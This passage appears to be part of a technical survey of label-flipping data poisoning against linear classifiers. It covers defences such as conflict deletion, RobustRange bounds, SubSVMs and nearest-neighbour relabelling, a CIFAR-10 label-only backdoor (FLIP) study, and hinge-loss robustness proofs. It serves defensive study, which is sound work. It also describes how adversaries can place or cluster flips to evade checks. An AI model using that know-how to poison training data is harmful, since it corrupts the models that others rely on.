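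Optimisation researchers call this task covering infeasible subsystems. Each example gives one inequality, each conflict is a set of inequalities that cannot all hold, and the goal is to remove the fewest inequalities so that no conflict remains. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2007) describes this as the maximum feasible subsystem problem, which is NP-hard and hard to approximate. Göke, Mendoza-Cadena and Mnich (2022), in *Resolving Infeasibility of Linear Systems*, examine when the running time can depend mainly on the number of inequalities to remove.

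The solver can also strengthen the integer program by adding, for each known conflict, the constraint that its δᵢ sum to at least 1. These constraints do not involve M, so they remain useful when the solver lets the δᵢ take fractional values. With r conflicts that share no examples, the lower bound starts at r or higher.

Every version of this search misses a flip that creates no conflict. If the adversary flips the label of (3, 1) in the eight-point example, or the labels of 11 and 12 on the line, the observed labels are separable, so the procedure stops before its first round and trains on the false labels.

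### Letting the margin replace the dimension

If the clean data have a known margin γ, the learner can find conflicts that a test for separability alone would miss. On clean labels, the Perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² corrections when the separating hyperplane passes through the origin. If it makes more, at least one of the examples it corrected on has a flipped label. The learner can stop at the first correction past the limit, so a conflict found this way has at most (R/γ)² + 1 examples, whatever the dimension.

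If the labels of the eight points are correct, the Perceptron makes at most 2.5 corrections. Suppose (3, 1) is marked −1 and the Perceptron visits (2, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1) in that order. It corrects on all three, which exceeds the limit, so at least one of their labels is false, even though a line can separate the observed labels. When the learner deletes the three points and restarts the Perceptron at (3, 0), it ends with the vertical axis as the boundary. The earlier bounds hold with (R/γ)² + 1 in place of d + 2.

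This still deletes many correct labels when the margin is narrow. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) gives a more accurate algorithm. With the data scaled to R = 1, its running time is exponential in 1/γ² but polynomial in d. If the clean data have margin γ, then given on the order of 1/(εγ)² examples, it finds a hyperplane whose error on the observed labels is at most 1.01η + ε. Since at most a fraction η of the labels are false, the hyperplane's error on clean data is at most 2.01η + ε, close to the 2η bound for the exact minimum.

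The algorithm uses the margin to narrow the search for the true weight vector. If almost every example is at least γ from the hyperplane, the true vector must have a nonzero component along at least one of the directions in which the data vary most. The algorithm computes roughly 1/γ² of these directions and tries a fine grid of candidate vectors in the space they span. For each candidate, it collects the misclassified examples, finds the directions in which those vary most, and tries a grid of corrections. After several rounds, at least one candidate is accurate, and the algorithm returns the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

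An earlier algorithm by Ben-David and Simon came within ε of the minimum, rather than of 1.01 times the minimum, but its running time was about (1/ε)^(1/γ²). Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that, if the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time to solve, no algorithm that returns a hyperplane can be much faster than theirs, even if it may exceed the minimum by any constant factor. Learners that may return other kinds of classifier can reduce the exponent from 1/γ² to 1/γ, but the known ones also need exponentially many examples.

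If R/γ is 5, there are about 2²⁵, or 33 million, candidates, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the texts about sports, where (R/γ)² was estimated at just under 10,000, the number of candidates would have thousands of digits. These algorithms therefore suit data with a wide margin in many dimensions, while enumerating hyperplanes is better for data in few dimensions.

The running time also depends on how we measure the margin. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) considers learners whose predictions must also withstand small changes to the features of a test point. If every coordinate can change by a small amount at once, the running time again depends on the dimension d, growing as d raised to a power of about 1/γ².

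### Bounds for a single target

The exact search is too slow for most real data, so Gupta and colleagues wrote a tool called RobustRange. It computes a lower and an upper bound on r, the smallest number of training labels that must change to allow the chosen label for the target.

For the lower bound, the method divides the training set at random into small parts, solves the integer program for each part together with the target, and adds up the minimums. The sum cannot exceed r, because a classifier that achieves r on the whole training set is also a permitted solution for each part. Each part's minimum is therefore at most the number of labels this classifier contradicts in that part, and these numbers add up to r.

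To find an upper bound on r, RobustRange adds copies of the target with the chosen label to the training set, then trains an ordinary linear classifier. It adds one more copy than there are original training examples. If the classifier gives the target the chosen label, r is at most the number of original training labels that the classifier contradicts. The tool trains ten classifiers and keeps the smallest count.

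Gupta and colleagues ran RobustRange on 15 data sets. Computing each bound took less than four minutes per target on average. The table shows average results for seven of the data sets. The last column gives the share of targets that received the chosen label after the researchers changed the labels found for the upper bound and trained a new classifier.

| Data set | Features | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper bound, share of labels | Attack succeeded |
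|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 16 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 16 | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38 | 2.9% | 55% |
| Essays (BERT) | 768 | 11,678 | 0.00 | 351 | 3.0% | 22% |
| Census income | 41 | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 3.2% | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt | 784 | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 12.9% | 98% |
| SST sentences (BERT) | 768 | 6,920 | 0.00 | 1,142 | 16.5% | 97% |
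| Loans | 18 | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 31.7% | 93% |

BERT is a language model that turns each text into a list of 768 numbers. Across all 15 data sets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to 32% of the training labels. The average lower bound was below one label on 11 of the data sets.

Many of the lower bounds are low because of how the tool divides the data. Hyperplanes in d dimensions have VC dimension d + 1, so a classifier can usually fit a part with at most d examples and still meet the target without any label changes. That part then adds nothing to the sum. Dividing the 6,920 SST sentences into 20 parts gives 346 examples per part in 768 dimensions, so the lower bound is almost certain to be zero. Larger parts would give better bounds, but the integer program would take much longer to solve.

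The upper bounds are also limited, because a large upper bound on inseparable data doesn't show that an attack would need many flips. By definition, r counts every label that the classifier contradicts, including those that no hyperplane could fit even without an attack. If the best linear classifier already contradicts 1,000 labels, r is at least 1,000, though a single flip might be enough to change a trained classifier's prediction.

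Changing r labels ensures that a suitable classifier exists, but the attack can still fail because the learner may choose a different one. For the digits, changing the labels that gave the upper bound produced the chosen prediction for only 17% of the targets.

The gap between the bounds matters most to someone who wants to know whether a particular prediction is safe. If the clean labels are separable, the point lies in the agreement region when r for the opposite label exceeds the flip budget. The average range for the essays, 0 to 351, does not show whether a typical prediction depends on one label or on hundreds. The lower bounds can still help with individual points. On the census data, the median lower bound was zero, but 5% of the targets had lower bounds above 500 labels.

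## Relabelling training points by majority vote

Relabelling predicts each training label from other examples and replaces the observed label when the two differ. The predictions can come from a vote among many small SVMs or among each example's nearest neighbours. Relabelling avoids the slow search for the fewest label changes and, unlike deleting conflicts, can still help when the observed labels are separable.

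### The SubSVMs algorithm

Laxman and colleagues call their method SubSVMs, short for subsampled bagging of SVMs. Bagging means training many classifiers on random samples of the same data and combining their predictions by vote. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Draw s examples with replacement. For each draw, toss a fair coin to choose one of the two observed classes, then pick an example from that class uniformly at random.
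2. Train an SVM on these s examples.
3. Repeat the first two steps until there are J SVMs.
4. Give every training example the label that most of the J SVMs predict for it.

The usual choice for s is log n or (log n)². For 1,000 examples, with natural logarithms, that means about 7 or 48 draws. The learner does not need to know the flip budget.

The eight-point picture shows how this can work. Suppose (3, 1) is marked −1. The observed labels are then separable, and an SVM trained on all eight points returns the tilted line. If each small SVM is instead trained on one example from each observed class, its boundary is the line halfway between the two examples. Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 leave out (3, 1), and each of those gives a line that runs between the two clusters and classifies all eight points correctly. At least about 80% of the small SVMs therefore classify (3, 1) correctly, and the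 majority vote restores its label.

The vote can even correct three flips on the right-hand side. These flips leave one positive label and seven negative ones, three of them false. Four of the seven possible pairs are clean, which is still a majority.

However, the vote favours a wide margin even if the true classifier does not have one. If the true label of (3, 1) were −1 and the tilted line were h*, the same vote would change this correct label to +1.

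### Why small subsets help

If 5% of the labels are false and the learner draws examples uniformly, the probability that all the drawn labels are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for 10 draws and about 8% for 50. With up to 13 draws per voter, more than half of the voters are, on average, trained on only correct labels.

Small subsets help because many of them contain no false labels, even though the expected share of false labels is 5% at every subset size.

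Small subsets also separate coordinated flips. An attack such as ALFA chooses false labels that a different hyperplane can fit, and a learner that uses the whole data set trains on all of them at once. Only about 9% of subsets of ten points contain two or more false labels.

The method loses accuracy because an SVM trained on ten correct examples is usually less accurate than one trained on 1,000. It therefore needs data that a classifier can learn to label from very few examples.

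### Regularity

Laxman and colleagues call the clean data r-regular at (δ, θ) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, an SVM trained on r or more random draws misclassifies at most a fraction θ of the data. Both δ and θ must be below one half. The draws may favour some examples over others, as long as the error is weighted the same way, so the definition also covers class-balanced draws.

Separability with a margin implies regularity for some r. Every subset of the clean data is separable with margin at least γ, so an SVM trained on it has at least that margin. A standard theorem then limits its error to

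(c/r) · ((R²/γ²) log² r + log(1/δ)),

where c is a constant. For a fixed R/γ this falls towards zero as r grows, so it eventually drops below any chosen θ. The r at which it does so depends on R/γ, δ and θ, but not on n or d.

That r can be enormous. Laxman and colleagues do not give a value for c, but *Margin Distribution Bounds on Generalization* (Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, 1998) gives a similar bound with explicit constants. For the eight-point picture, where (R/γ)² is 2.5, this bound guarantees an error below 10% only after about 1.5 million draws, although one example from each class is actually enough.

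*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2020) removed the log² factor for separable data, leaving an error of order (R/γ)²/r. Up to a constant, this is the best possible guarantee when d is at least (R/γ)². For θ = 0.1 and ignoring constants, r is then about 25 for the eight points and up to 100,000 for the texts about sports. SubSVMs would draw at most 85 examples from a training set of 10,000. Regularity at such small sizes is therefore a much stronger assumption than separability. Two compact, distant clusters satisfy it, but many separable data sets do not.

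### Why the classes get equal weight

Uniform draws fail when the adversary shrinks an already small class. If the adversary marks 40 of the 50 spam messages in the 1,000-message example as harmless, ten spam labels remain. About 62% of uniform subsets of 48 contain none of them, so most of the voters are trained on a single class and classify every message as harmless. A class-balanced subset draws half its examples from the ten spam labels, which are all correct, and half from the 990 harmless labels, of which 4% are false.

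If the adversary instead marks 40 harmless messages as spam, balanced sampling raises the share of false labels in the subsets. Of the 90 spam labels, 44% are now false, so a balanced subset contains 22% false labels on average, compared with 4% in a uniform one. Each false label also reaches about 23% of the voters, up from 5%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* describes voting over disjoint parts of the data, where one flipped label can affect only one voter.

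The two classes get equal weights because the direction of the attack is unknown. If the number of flipped labels is at most ρ times the size of the smaller class, a draw from either observed class has a correct label with probability at least 1/(1 + ρ), whichever way the labels are flipped. Choosing the class with a fair coin therefore produces a correct example of each class with probability at least 1/(2(1 + ρ)) per draw, which is 29% at ρ = 0.75. A biased coin would lower this probability for one of the classes, and the adversary could attack that class.

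Laxman and colleagues formalise this in a lemma about q, the probability that a subset has fewer than r/2 correct examples of some class. They show that a fair coin minimises a worst-case upper bound on q once the subset size s is somewhat larger than 2r. For r = 20, s must be at least 54. They note that in smaller subsets a fair coin may be the worst choice.

### What the main theorem proves

The main theorem of Laxman and colleagues states that SubSVMs can recover the clean labels perfectly. To prove it, they first bound the average error of one subset classifier and then analyze the majority vote.

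Suppose a subset contains at least r/2 correct examples of each class. The proof sets aside r of these and allows for the possibility that the other s − r are all false. Each of those adds a limited penalty, because no example lies farther than 2R from the edge of the margin. The margin theorem then gives an upper bound ε on the classifier's error over class-balanced draws with observed labels. Going from balanced to uniform draws at most doubles the error, and going from observed to clean labels adds at most the flip rate η. Allowing also for the chance q + δ that a subset is unsuitable, the average error is at most

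φ = q + δ + (1 − q − δ)(2ε + η).

In the last step, Laxman and colleagues assume φ < ½ and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent votes strays far from its expected value. They find that the vote is wrong with probability at most exp(−2J(½ − φ)²). This is practically zero with enough voters, so they conclude that the vote is right about every training example.

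That step uses φ in place of φ(x), the probability that a random subset's classifier is wrong at x. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the votes on one example, so the relevant quantity is φ(x). The quantity φ is an average over both random subsets and training examples, so it can be below one half even when φ(x) is one half or more for some examples.

Suppose there are 100 training examples and every subset classifier is wrong on the same ten. Then φ = 0.1, and for 1,000 classifiers the formula gives an error probability below 10⁻¹³⁸, even though the majority vote is certain to be wrong on those ten.

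Such shared errors can arise on the line of twenty points with a true threshold of 10 when the adversary flips the labels of 11 and 12. If each voter is trained on one example from each observed class, about 54% of the voters classify 12 as positive, so the vote restores its label. But about 54% also classify 11 as negative, and adding voters only makes the majority more likely to choose that wrong label. With larger subsets, most voters put the threshold close to 12.5, and both labels stay wrong. As shown earlier for this example, no repair method is guaranteed to recover them.

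#### The correct conclusion

A bound on the voters' average error limits how many examples the vote gets wrong. The vote errs at x only if at least half of the voters do, which makes their average error at x at least 1/2. The share of training examples the vote gets wrong is therefore at most twice the average error of the J voters. That average is close to φ when J is large, so the limit is about 2φ. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, prove this factor of two for any set of voters, including on a finite training set. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) derives it from Markov's inequality.

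The factor of two is sometimes exact. If half of the voters err on the same 20 examples out of 100 and the other half make no mistakes, the average error is 10% and the vote is tied on 20% of the examples. But a vote can also do much better than its members. Germain and colleagues therefore add the voters' average disagreement, which is the probability that two random voters give different answers. If φ is the average error and D the disagreement, the error of the vote is at most

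1 − (1 − 2φ)²/(1 − 2D).

When each voter errs on a different random tenth of the examples, D is 0.18 and the bound is zero. When all the voters err on the same tenth, D is zero and the bound is 36%, which is weaker than the 20% from the factor of two. The learner can measure D without any clean labels, but it cannot measure φ directly.

The corrected theorem has another weakness for label repair. The bound on φ includes the flip rate η, so 2φ is at least 2η, whereas leaving the observed labels unchanged guarantees that at most a fraction η of them are wrong.

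Guaranteeing perfect recovery requires a bound on φ(x) for every example. If φ(x) is at most 0.4 for each of 1,000 examples, 576 voters are enough to label all of them correctly with 99% probability. In the eight-point picture, with one flip and one example per class in each subset, φ(x) is at most 0.2 at every point, and 38 voters are enough.

#### Whether the bound is ever positive

The theorem also states how many flips the method tolerates. In this report's notation, the condition is

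η < 1 − 2θ − 1/(2(1 − q − δ)) − 4c · (R²/γ²) · ((s − r)/s) · log² s.

The theorem allows flips only if the right-hand side is positive. The lemma on balanced sampling requires s ≥ 2r, so (s − r)/s is at least ½. Two examples of opposite classes are at least 2γ apart and at most 2R apart, so R ≥ γ. The third term is at least ½. The right-hand side is therefore below ½ − 2c log² s, which is positive only if c log² s is less than ¼. A subset needs at least one correct example per class, and the lemma then requires s to be at least 6. So c would have to be below 0.08, and below 0.02 for s = 48.

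The constant c cannot be that small. Consider two equally common points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1. Two random draws give the same point twice with probability ½. A line through the origin can then classify the drawn point correctly with margin 1/√2 but misclassify the other, giving an error of 50%. The margin theorem must allow for this case for every δ below ½, so c must be at least 0.6. The right-hand side is then below −3, even for the smallest permitted subset, so the theorem does not cover even one flip.

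The right-hand side is also negative when s = r. This choice removes the last term, but it requires all the draws to be correct and to split exactly evenly between the classes. That happens at most half the time, so the third term exceeds 1.

A sharper margin theorem alone does not solve the problem. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved the best possible bound of this kind, up to constants, for classifiers that miss the margin on some training examples. The bound is the share of examples that miss the margin plus terms that shrink as the sample grows. The proof for SubSVMs allows at least half of the labels in each subset to be false, so the share that misses the margin can reach 50% on its own. A useful theorem would have to be based on the number of false labels that a subset is likely to contain, which is two or three in 48 at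 a flip rate of 5% with equal classes.

### Experiments with SubSVMs

The algorithm may still work in practice, even though it has no valid guarantee. Laxman and colleagues first tested it on artificial separable data, with 1,000 points in 2, 16 or 30 dimensions. The two classes were bell-shaped clusters whose centres were more than six standard deviations apart, with an enforced margin of 0.2. In every test, the number of flipped labels was 75% of the size of the smaller class, which made up 5% to 50% of the data.

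With balanced sampling, 128 voters were enough to correct the labels nearly perfectly, even in the worst case tested. With uniform sampling, accuracy was about 60% lower in the worst case and 20% lower on average. These compact clusters are close to ideal for the method because almost any correctly labelled pair of examples gives a good boundary.

The second set of experiments used 13 standard UCI data sets that are not linearly separable. SubSVMs used 1,000 voters, each trained on a subset of (log n)² examples, with the same settings throughout. Laxman and colleagues compared it mainly with a single SVM whose settings they tuned on the clean test labels, which a learner would not have in practice. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

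The table shows six of the data sets. The attack columns are for the hardest direction, in which the adversary flips only labels in the smaller class. The last column gives the share of all test examples that SubSVMs misclassified under this attack.

| Data set | Flip rate | Tuned SVM, clean labels | SubSVMs, clean labels | Tuned SVM, attacked | SubSVMs, attacked | SubSVMs error, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
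| mushrooms | 36% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 3% |
| splice | 36% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 21% |
| svmguide1 | 26% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 4% |
| a1a | 18% | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 20% |
| w1a | 2.2% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 14% |
| w5a | 2.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 7% |

Class balancing explains much of the result on mushrooms. About 2,203 of the 2,937 examples in the smaller class had their labels flipped, so false labels outnumbered correct ones in that class by three to one, and an ordinary SVM learns the majority label. SubSVMs takes half of its draws from the 734 examples still correctly labelled as the smaller class, and half from the examples labelled as the other class, 41% of which are mislabelled. Among the drawn examples that truly belong to the smaller class, about 71% therefore have correct labels.

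When half of the flips went in each direction, this advantage mostly disappeared on the data sets with roughly equal classes. SubSVMs scored 0.98 on mushrooms against 0.99 for the tuned SVM, and 0.74 on splice against 0.73. With no flips, SubSVMs scored lower on splice, at 0.86 against 0.91.

Relabelling could also leave more wrong labels than the adversary created, a problem that balanced accuracy hides. On w1a, the adversary flipped 2.2% of the labels, but SubSVMs misclassified 14% of the test examples. If the vote is about as accurate on the training examples, relabelling them would create several times more errors than the adversary did. The test error exceeded the flip rate on all ten data sets with unequal classes, in all three attack directions reported. It was lower only on mushrooms, splice and svmguide1.

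Training all 1,000 small SVMs took 3 to 8 seconds, compared with 43 to 1,433 seconds for the tuned SVM. An SVM's training time grows much faster than the number of examples, so training many small ones takes less time than training one large one.

#### Random flips and curved boundaries

Laxman and colleagues chose the direction of the flips but picked the examples within each class at random. In the mushroom data, this left about 71% of the labels correct in every part of the smaller class. An adversary that optimised its choice of examples could flip every label in one part of the class and none in the rest. Almost every voter would then learn the same wrong boundary, so the majority vote would keep the flipped labels.

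The UCI experiments also used RBF kernels, which allow curved boundaries and probably made the task easier. Xiao and colleagues suggest that flips far from the boundary may generally not affect non-linear SVMs. Unlike a straight boundary, a curved one can bend around a distant false label without moving as a whole. These experiments did not test how well SubSVMs corrects optimised flips with linear voters.

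### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu's defence takes a vote among neighbouring examples, so it trains no classifier until relabelling is finished. For each training example, the learner finds the m nearest other examples and the most common label among them. If the share of these neighbours with that label is at least t, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, the example receives that label. Otherwise it keeps its current label. The learner can repeat the procedure until no label changes.

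Flips far from the boundary do the most damage to a linear classifier. A majority vote can correct them because a mislabelled point there usually has correctly labelled neighbours. On the line of twenty points with the labels of 3 and 18 flipped, a vote among each point's four neighbours is enough to restore both labels, if ties leave a label unchanged.

As shown earlier, when the data has a margin γ, a label is provably false if the example has more neighbours with the opposite label within a distance of 2γ than the adversary has flips. The nearest-neighbour rule does not depend on the distance or the number of flips, so it also relabels many examples whose labels have not been proved false.

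#### Thresholds and results

With two classes, at least half of an example's neighbours always have the most common label, so a threshold of t = 0.5 gives every example its neighbours' majority label. Paudice and colleagues used this setting in their main experiment, on the three data sets they had attacked, again with 100 training examples.

With 20 optimised flips, training on the repaired data gave about the same error as training on clean data for the cancer and spam sets, and a very slightly higher error for the digits. Without an attack, the repair raised the error a little, probably because it changed some correct labels.

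On the cancer data, a larger m worked better when there were many flips, and a smaller m was slightly better when there were few. The threshold t mattered more. A higher t left more false labels in place, while a lower t did slightly more harm to clean data.

These results depended on trusted labels, because Paudice and colleagues chose m by measuring performance on 100 validation examples that the adversary could not alter. The training set also had 100 examples, so a learner could train on the trusted examples instead. The defence is more useful when there are far more untrusted examples than trusted ones, but the main experiment did not cover that case.

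#### Near the boundary and in clusters

An example near the boundary may have most of its neighbours on the other side, in which case the rule replaces a correct label. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to affect both classes about equally, so that the errors largely cancel. That is doubtful when the classes differ in size. If the adversary has marked 40 of 50 spam messages as harmless, and spam messages mostly resemble one another, then about 80% of the neighbours of each of the other ten are marked harmless. The rule would usually relabel those ten too, leaving no messages marked as spam. Balanced sampling in SubSVMs protects against this attack.

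Majority voting can fail to correct flipped labels that lie close together, because each counts as a vote for the others. Suppose the adversary flips the labels of 16, 17, 18 and 19 on the line, and the learner again uses four neighbours. All four false labels remain, because at least half of each point's neighbours also have false labels. The point 20 had a correct label, but all its neighbours have false ones, so it is relabelled incorrectly and the number of errors rises to five. A search for the minimum-disagreement classifier would correct every label, because the true threshold disagrees with only four observed labels and every other threshold disagrees with at least five. The neighbour rule fails here because it does not use the fact that a single threshold separates the clean labels.

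Repeating the procedure does not always help. In the eight-point example, if the adversary flips (3, 1) and (3, −1) and each point has three neighbours, the first round corrects both labels but turns (2, 0) and (3, 0) negative. The second round reverses all four changes, so the labels keep alternating between the same two states. Paudice and colleagues left the study of coordinated flips to future research.

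### Neighbour checks and the retrained classifier

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (October 2026), Dey and Islam tested how well neighbours reveal false labels in a much larger problem, using 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They used an attack called FLIP, which installs a backdoor by changing only the labels. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a classifier give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. Flipping 3% of the labels made a neural network mistake 99.7% of trucks for deer when the pattern was present.

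Dey and Islam scored every example by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. They summarised the scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The result depended mainly on which features were used to measure distance. In an attack that made the network misclassify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the network trained on the false labels, because that network had learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats. The same check scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without the labels. It scored 0.995 with features from a network trained on clean labels, which shows that the false labels had spoiled the first set of features.

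A linear classifier on fixed features avoids this problem, since flipping labels cannot change the features. But the features still have to place similar examples close together. DINOv2 had learned from web images resembling those in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam did not test it on unfamiliar kinds of images.

They then deleted the most suspicious examples and retrained the network. Better detection did not always make the classifier safer. A refined version of the neighbour score, which also used the degree of similarity, ranked the false labels better, as measured by AUROC, in both attacks compared. But after the same number of deletions, it left the backdoor working more often, on 11.4% of the truck images instead of 8.6%, and on 56.9% of the dog images instead of 53.6%. AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, including the examples too far down to be deleted.

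Comparing each image with the average of every class worked better against the original attack, reducing the backdoor's success to 0.2% on trucks and about 25% on dogs. With two classes, this comparison is itself a linear classifier. But when the attacker chose dog labels to evade this check, it found only 1.4% of them, while the simple neighbour count found 58.5%.

Catching more flipped labels also stopped helping after a point. In one comparison, one check found 45% of the flipped labels and another found 28%, but the backdoor's success rate after retraining differed by only about two percentage points. Dey and Islam only deleted examples, and they list relabelling as a possible next step.

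They also counted how many images an attacker could relabel without the new label differing from most of the neighbours' labels. There were none for trucks relabelled as deer and 265 for dogs relabelled as cats. The comparison with class averages removed the truck-to-deer backdoor almost completely. The count assumes that all the neighbours still have their clean labels, so it underestimates how many images an attacker could relabel when several flips fall in the same region.

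## Why ordinary hinge-loss training can tolerate flipped labels

Relabelling and deletion both try to repair the training set before the final fit, but a learner can also keep every observed label and just minimise the hinge loss. Depending on where the examples lie, an SVM trained this way can be unaffected by a large share of false labels, or a few percent of them can reverse all its predictions.

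### A failure in one dimension

Suppose all the examples lie on a line, 95% of them at the point 0.05 and 5% at the point 1, and all are truly positive. The classifier has a single weight w and no constant term, so it returns sign(wx), and any positive w classifies everything correctly. The adversary flips the labels of the 5% at the point 1. The average hinge loss is then

0.95 · max(0, 1 − 0.05w) + 0.05 · max(0, 1 + w).

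At w = 20, the correct labels have zero hinge loss and each false label has a loss of 21, so the average loss is 1.05. At w = −1, the false labels have zero loss and each correct label has a loss of 1.05, so the average is 0.9975. This is the minimum over all w, so training returns a classifier that predicts −1 everywhere, which contradicts 95% of the observed labels and all of the clean ones.

Now suppose that only 4% of the examples lie at 1, and the adversary flips their labels. The average loss is 0.84 at w = 20 and 1.008 at w = −1, so training returns the right classifier. It returns the wrong one once the share of examples that lie at 1 with a false label passes one in 21, or 4.76%.

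This number follows from the slopes of the hinge loss at w = 0. The loss on each correctly labeled example at 0.05 has slope -0.05, and the loss on each flipped example at 1 has slope 1. One flipped example therefore cancels the effect of twenty correctly labeled ones.

Tuning the SVM's penalty λw² does not help, because its slope is zero at w = 0, so it can shrink w but cannot change its sign. Switching to another convex loss, such as the logistic loss, does not help either. At w = 0, y(wx) is zero for every example, so changing the loss multiplies every example's slope by the same factor and leaves the sign of their sum unchanged.

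*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) uses a symmetrical version of this data set, with a mirror image of each group on the negative side. The symmetry makes a constant term b useless, so the failure also affects classifiers that have one. If the adversary can place the large groups as close to zero as it likes, any flip rate above zero is enough to reverse the classifier.

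### Training as a balance of pulls

Talwar found conditions under which this cannot happen. The features are scaled so that no example is longer than 1, and the learner minimises the total hinge loss over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ. This limit is just large enough for the true classifier to have zero loss on every clean example.

Moving w in the direction yx reduces the loss of any example with y(w·x) below 1, so we can think of yx as that example's pull on w. An example with y(w·x) above 1 exerts no pull. At the minimum, the pulls sum to zero unless w has reached its maximum length. In that case their sum may be nonzero, but it must point along w, because otherwise the learner could reduce the loss by turning w.

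Let v* be the unit normal to the true hyperplane, pointing to the positive side. Every unflipped example with a nonzero hinge-loss gradient pulls w in the direction v* by at least γ. Every flipped example with a nonzero gradient pulls w in the opposite direction, by at least γ and possibly by as much as 1. Whether the net pull is toward v* depends on how many unflipped examples pull when w makes a mistake, and on how large the combined pull of the flipped examples can be.

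#### Dense pancakes

For a unit vector u, the signed position of an example (x, y) is y(u·x). An example's pancake contains all examples whose signed positions are within τ of its own. It is a slab, thin in the direction u and unlimited in all others. A pancake is dense if it contains at least a fraction ρ of the clean data. The data satisfy the dense-pancake condition with parameters τ, ρ and β if, for every u, all but a fraction β of the examples have dense pancakes.

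Two examples in the same pancake can be far apart, even at right angles to each other, as long as they have nearly the same position along u. In high dimensions, this makes the condition much weaker than requiring every example to have near neighbours.

For a Gaussian cluster with standard deviation σ in every direction, Talwar proves the condition with τ = 2σ√(2 ln(1/β)) and ρ = 1 − β. With β = 1%, τ is about 6.1σ. The positions along any u again follow a bell curve, so at least 99% of them lie within about 3σ of the centre, and any two of those are at most about 6.1σ apart. An equal mixture of several such clusters also satisfies the condition, with ρ divided by the number of clusters.

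#### The hereditary sum norm

The sum norm of a set of examples is the length of the sum of their pulls. The hereditary sum norm is the largest sum norm of any subset. Talwar uses the largest because some of the flipped examples may fit w so well that they exert no pull, and we don't know in advance which ones. Two examples with pulls of length 1 in opposite directions have a sum norm of 0 but a hereditary sum norm of 1.

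For k flipped examples of length at most 1, the hereditary sum norm is at most k. It equals k when all of them have length 1 and pull in the same direction, as in the one-dimensional example. If 100 flipped examples of length 1 pull at right angles to one another, the norm is only 10.

### The proof

Let S be the hereditary sum norm of the flipped examples, and let w be the classifier that training returns. For a clean example z, let m be the number of unflipped examples in the pancake around z in the direction of w, with τ = γ/2. If 0.87γm is greater than S, then w classifies z correctly.

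1. Since w misclassifies z, the signed position of z along w is zero or negative. The other examples in the pancake have signed positions of at most γ/2. Because ‖w‖ is at most 1/γ, their values of y(w·x) are at most ½, so all m unflipped examples exert their full pull.
2. Measured along v*, these m examples contribute at least γm, and the other unflipped examples contribute zero or more. The flipped examples subtract at most S. The total is positive, so the pulls do not cancel, and w must have reached its maximum length. The remainder then points along w, so w must make an angle of less than 90 degrees with v*.
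3. Now measure the pulls along the part of v* that is at right angles to w. The total in this direction must be zero. Each of the m examples contributes at least √(γ² − τ²), which is 0.87γ. Another unflipped example could contribute a negative amount only if its signed position along w were greater than γ. But then y(w·x) would be greater than 1, and the example would exert no pull. The total is therefore at least 0.87γm − S, which is positive, and this is a contradiction.

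Talwar's published proof uses the third argument for every w of maximum length. It divides by the cosine of the angle between w and v*, which gives the wrong inequality when the angle is more than 90 degrees. The second step above covers those cases, so the result still holds.

If the pancake holds a share ρ of the unflipped examples, then m = (1 − η)ρn, and apart from the factor 0.87, the condition is (1 − η)ργn > S. In one dimension there is no sideways direction, so the third step and its factor are not needed. The unflipped examples in the one-dimensional data all lie at 0.05, so ρ = 1, and S = ηn. The condition becomes (1 − η)γ > η. It holds at a flip rate of 4%, where the two sides are 0.048 and 0.04, but fails at 5%, where they are 0.0475 and 0.05. The sides are equal at 4.76%, which is exactly the flip rate at which training switches from one answer to the other.

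An adversary can also reduce the number of clean examples in a pancake by flipping labels inside it. Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, point out that earlier proofs in this line assume the uncorrupted examples are an independent random sample, which is false if the adversary chose which examples to corrupt. When only labels change, a counting argument avoids this assumption. The adversary can flip at most ηn labels, so a pancake that held ρn clean examples before the attack still holds at least (ρ − η)n.

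The argument uses few properties of the hinge loss. The slope must have an upper limit, so that no example has unlimited influence. It must also be at least 1 wherever y(w·x) is ½ or less, and zero wherever y(w·x) is greater than 1. Talwar notes that the logistic loss qualifies if the learner cuts it off at y(w·x) = 1. The squared hinge loss does not qualify, because its slope keeps growing with the size of the mistake. A near-minimum is also good enough if the condition holds with a little to spare, so the result covers learners that stop gradient descent early.

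### Why flipped labels pull less than invented examples

An adversary who can replace whole examples can give all the replacements length 1 and the same direction. Then S = ηn, and ordinary training tolerates a corruption rate of order ργ. An adversary who only flips labels must work with the existing features.

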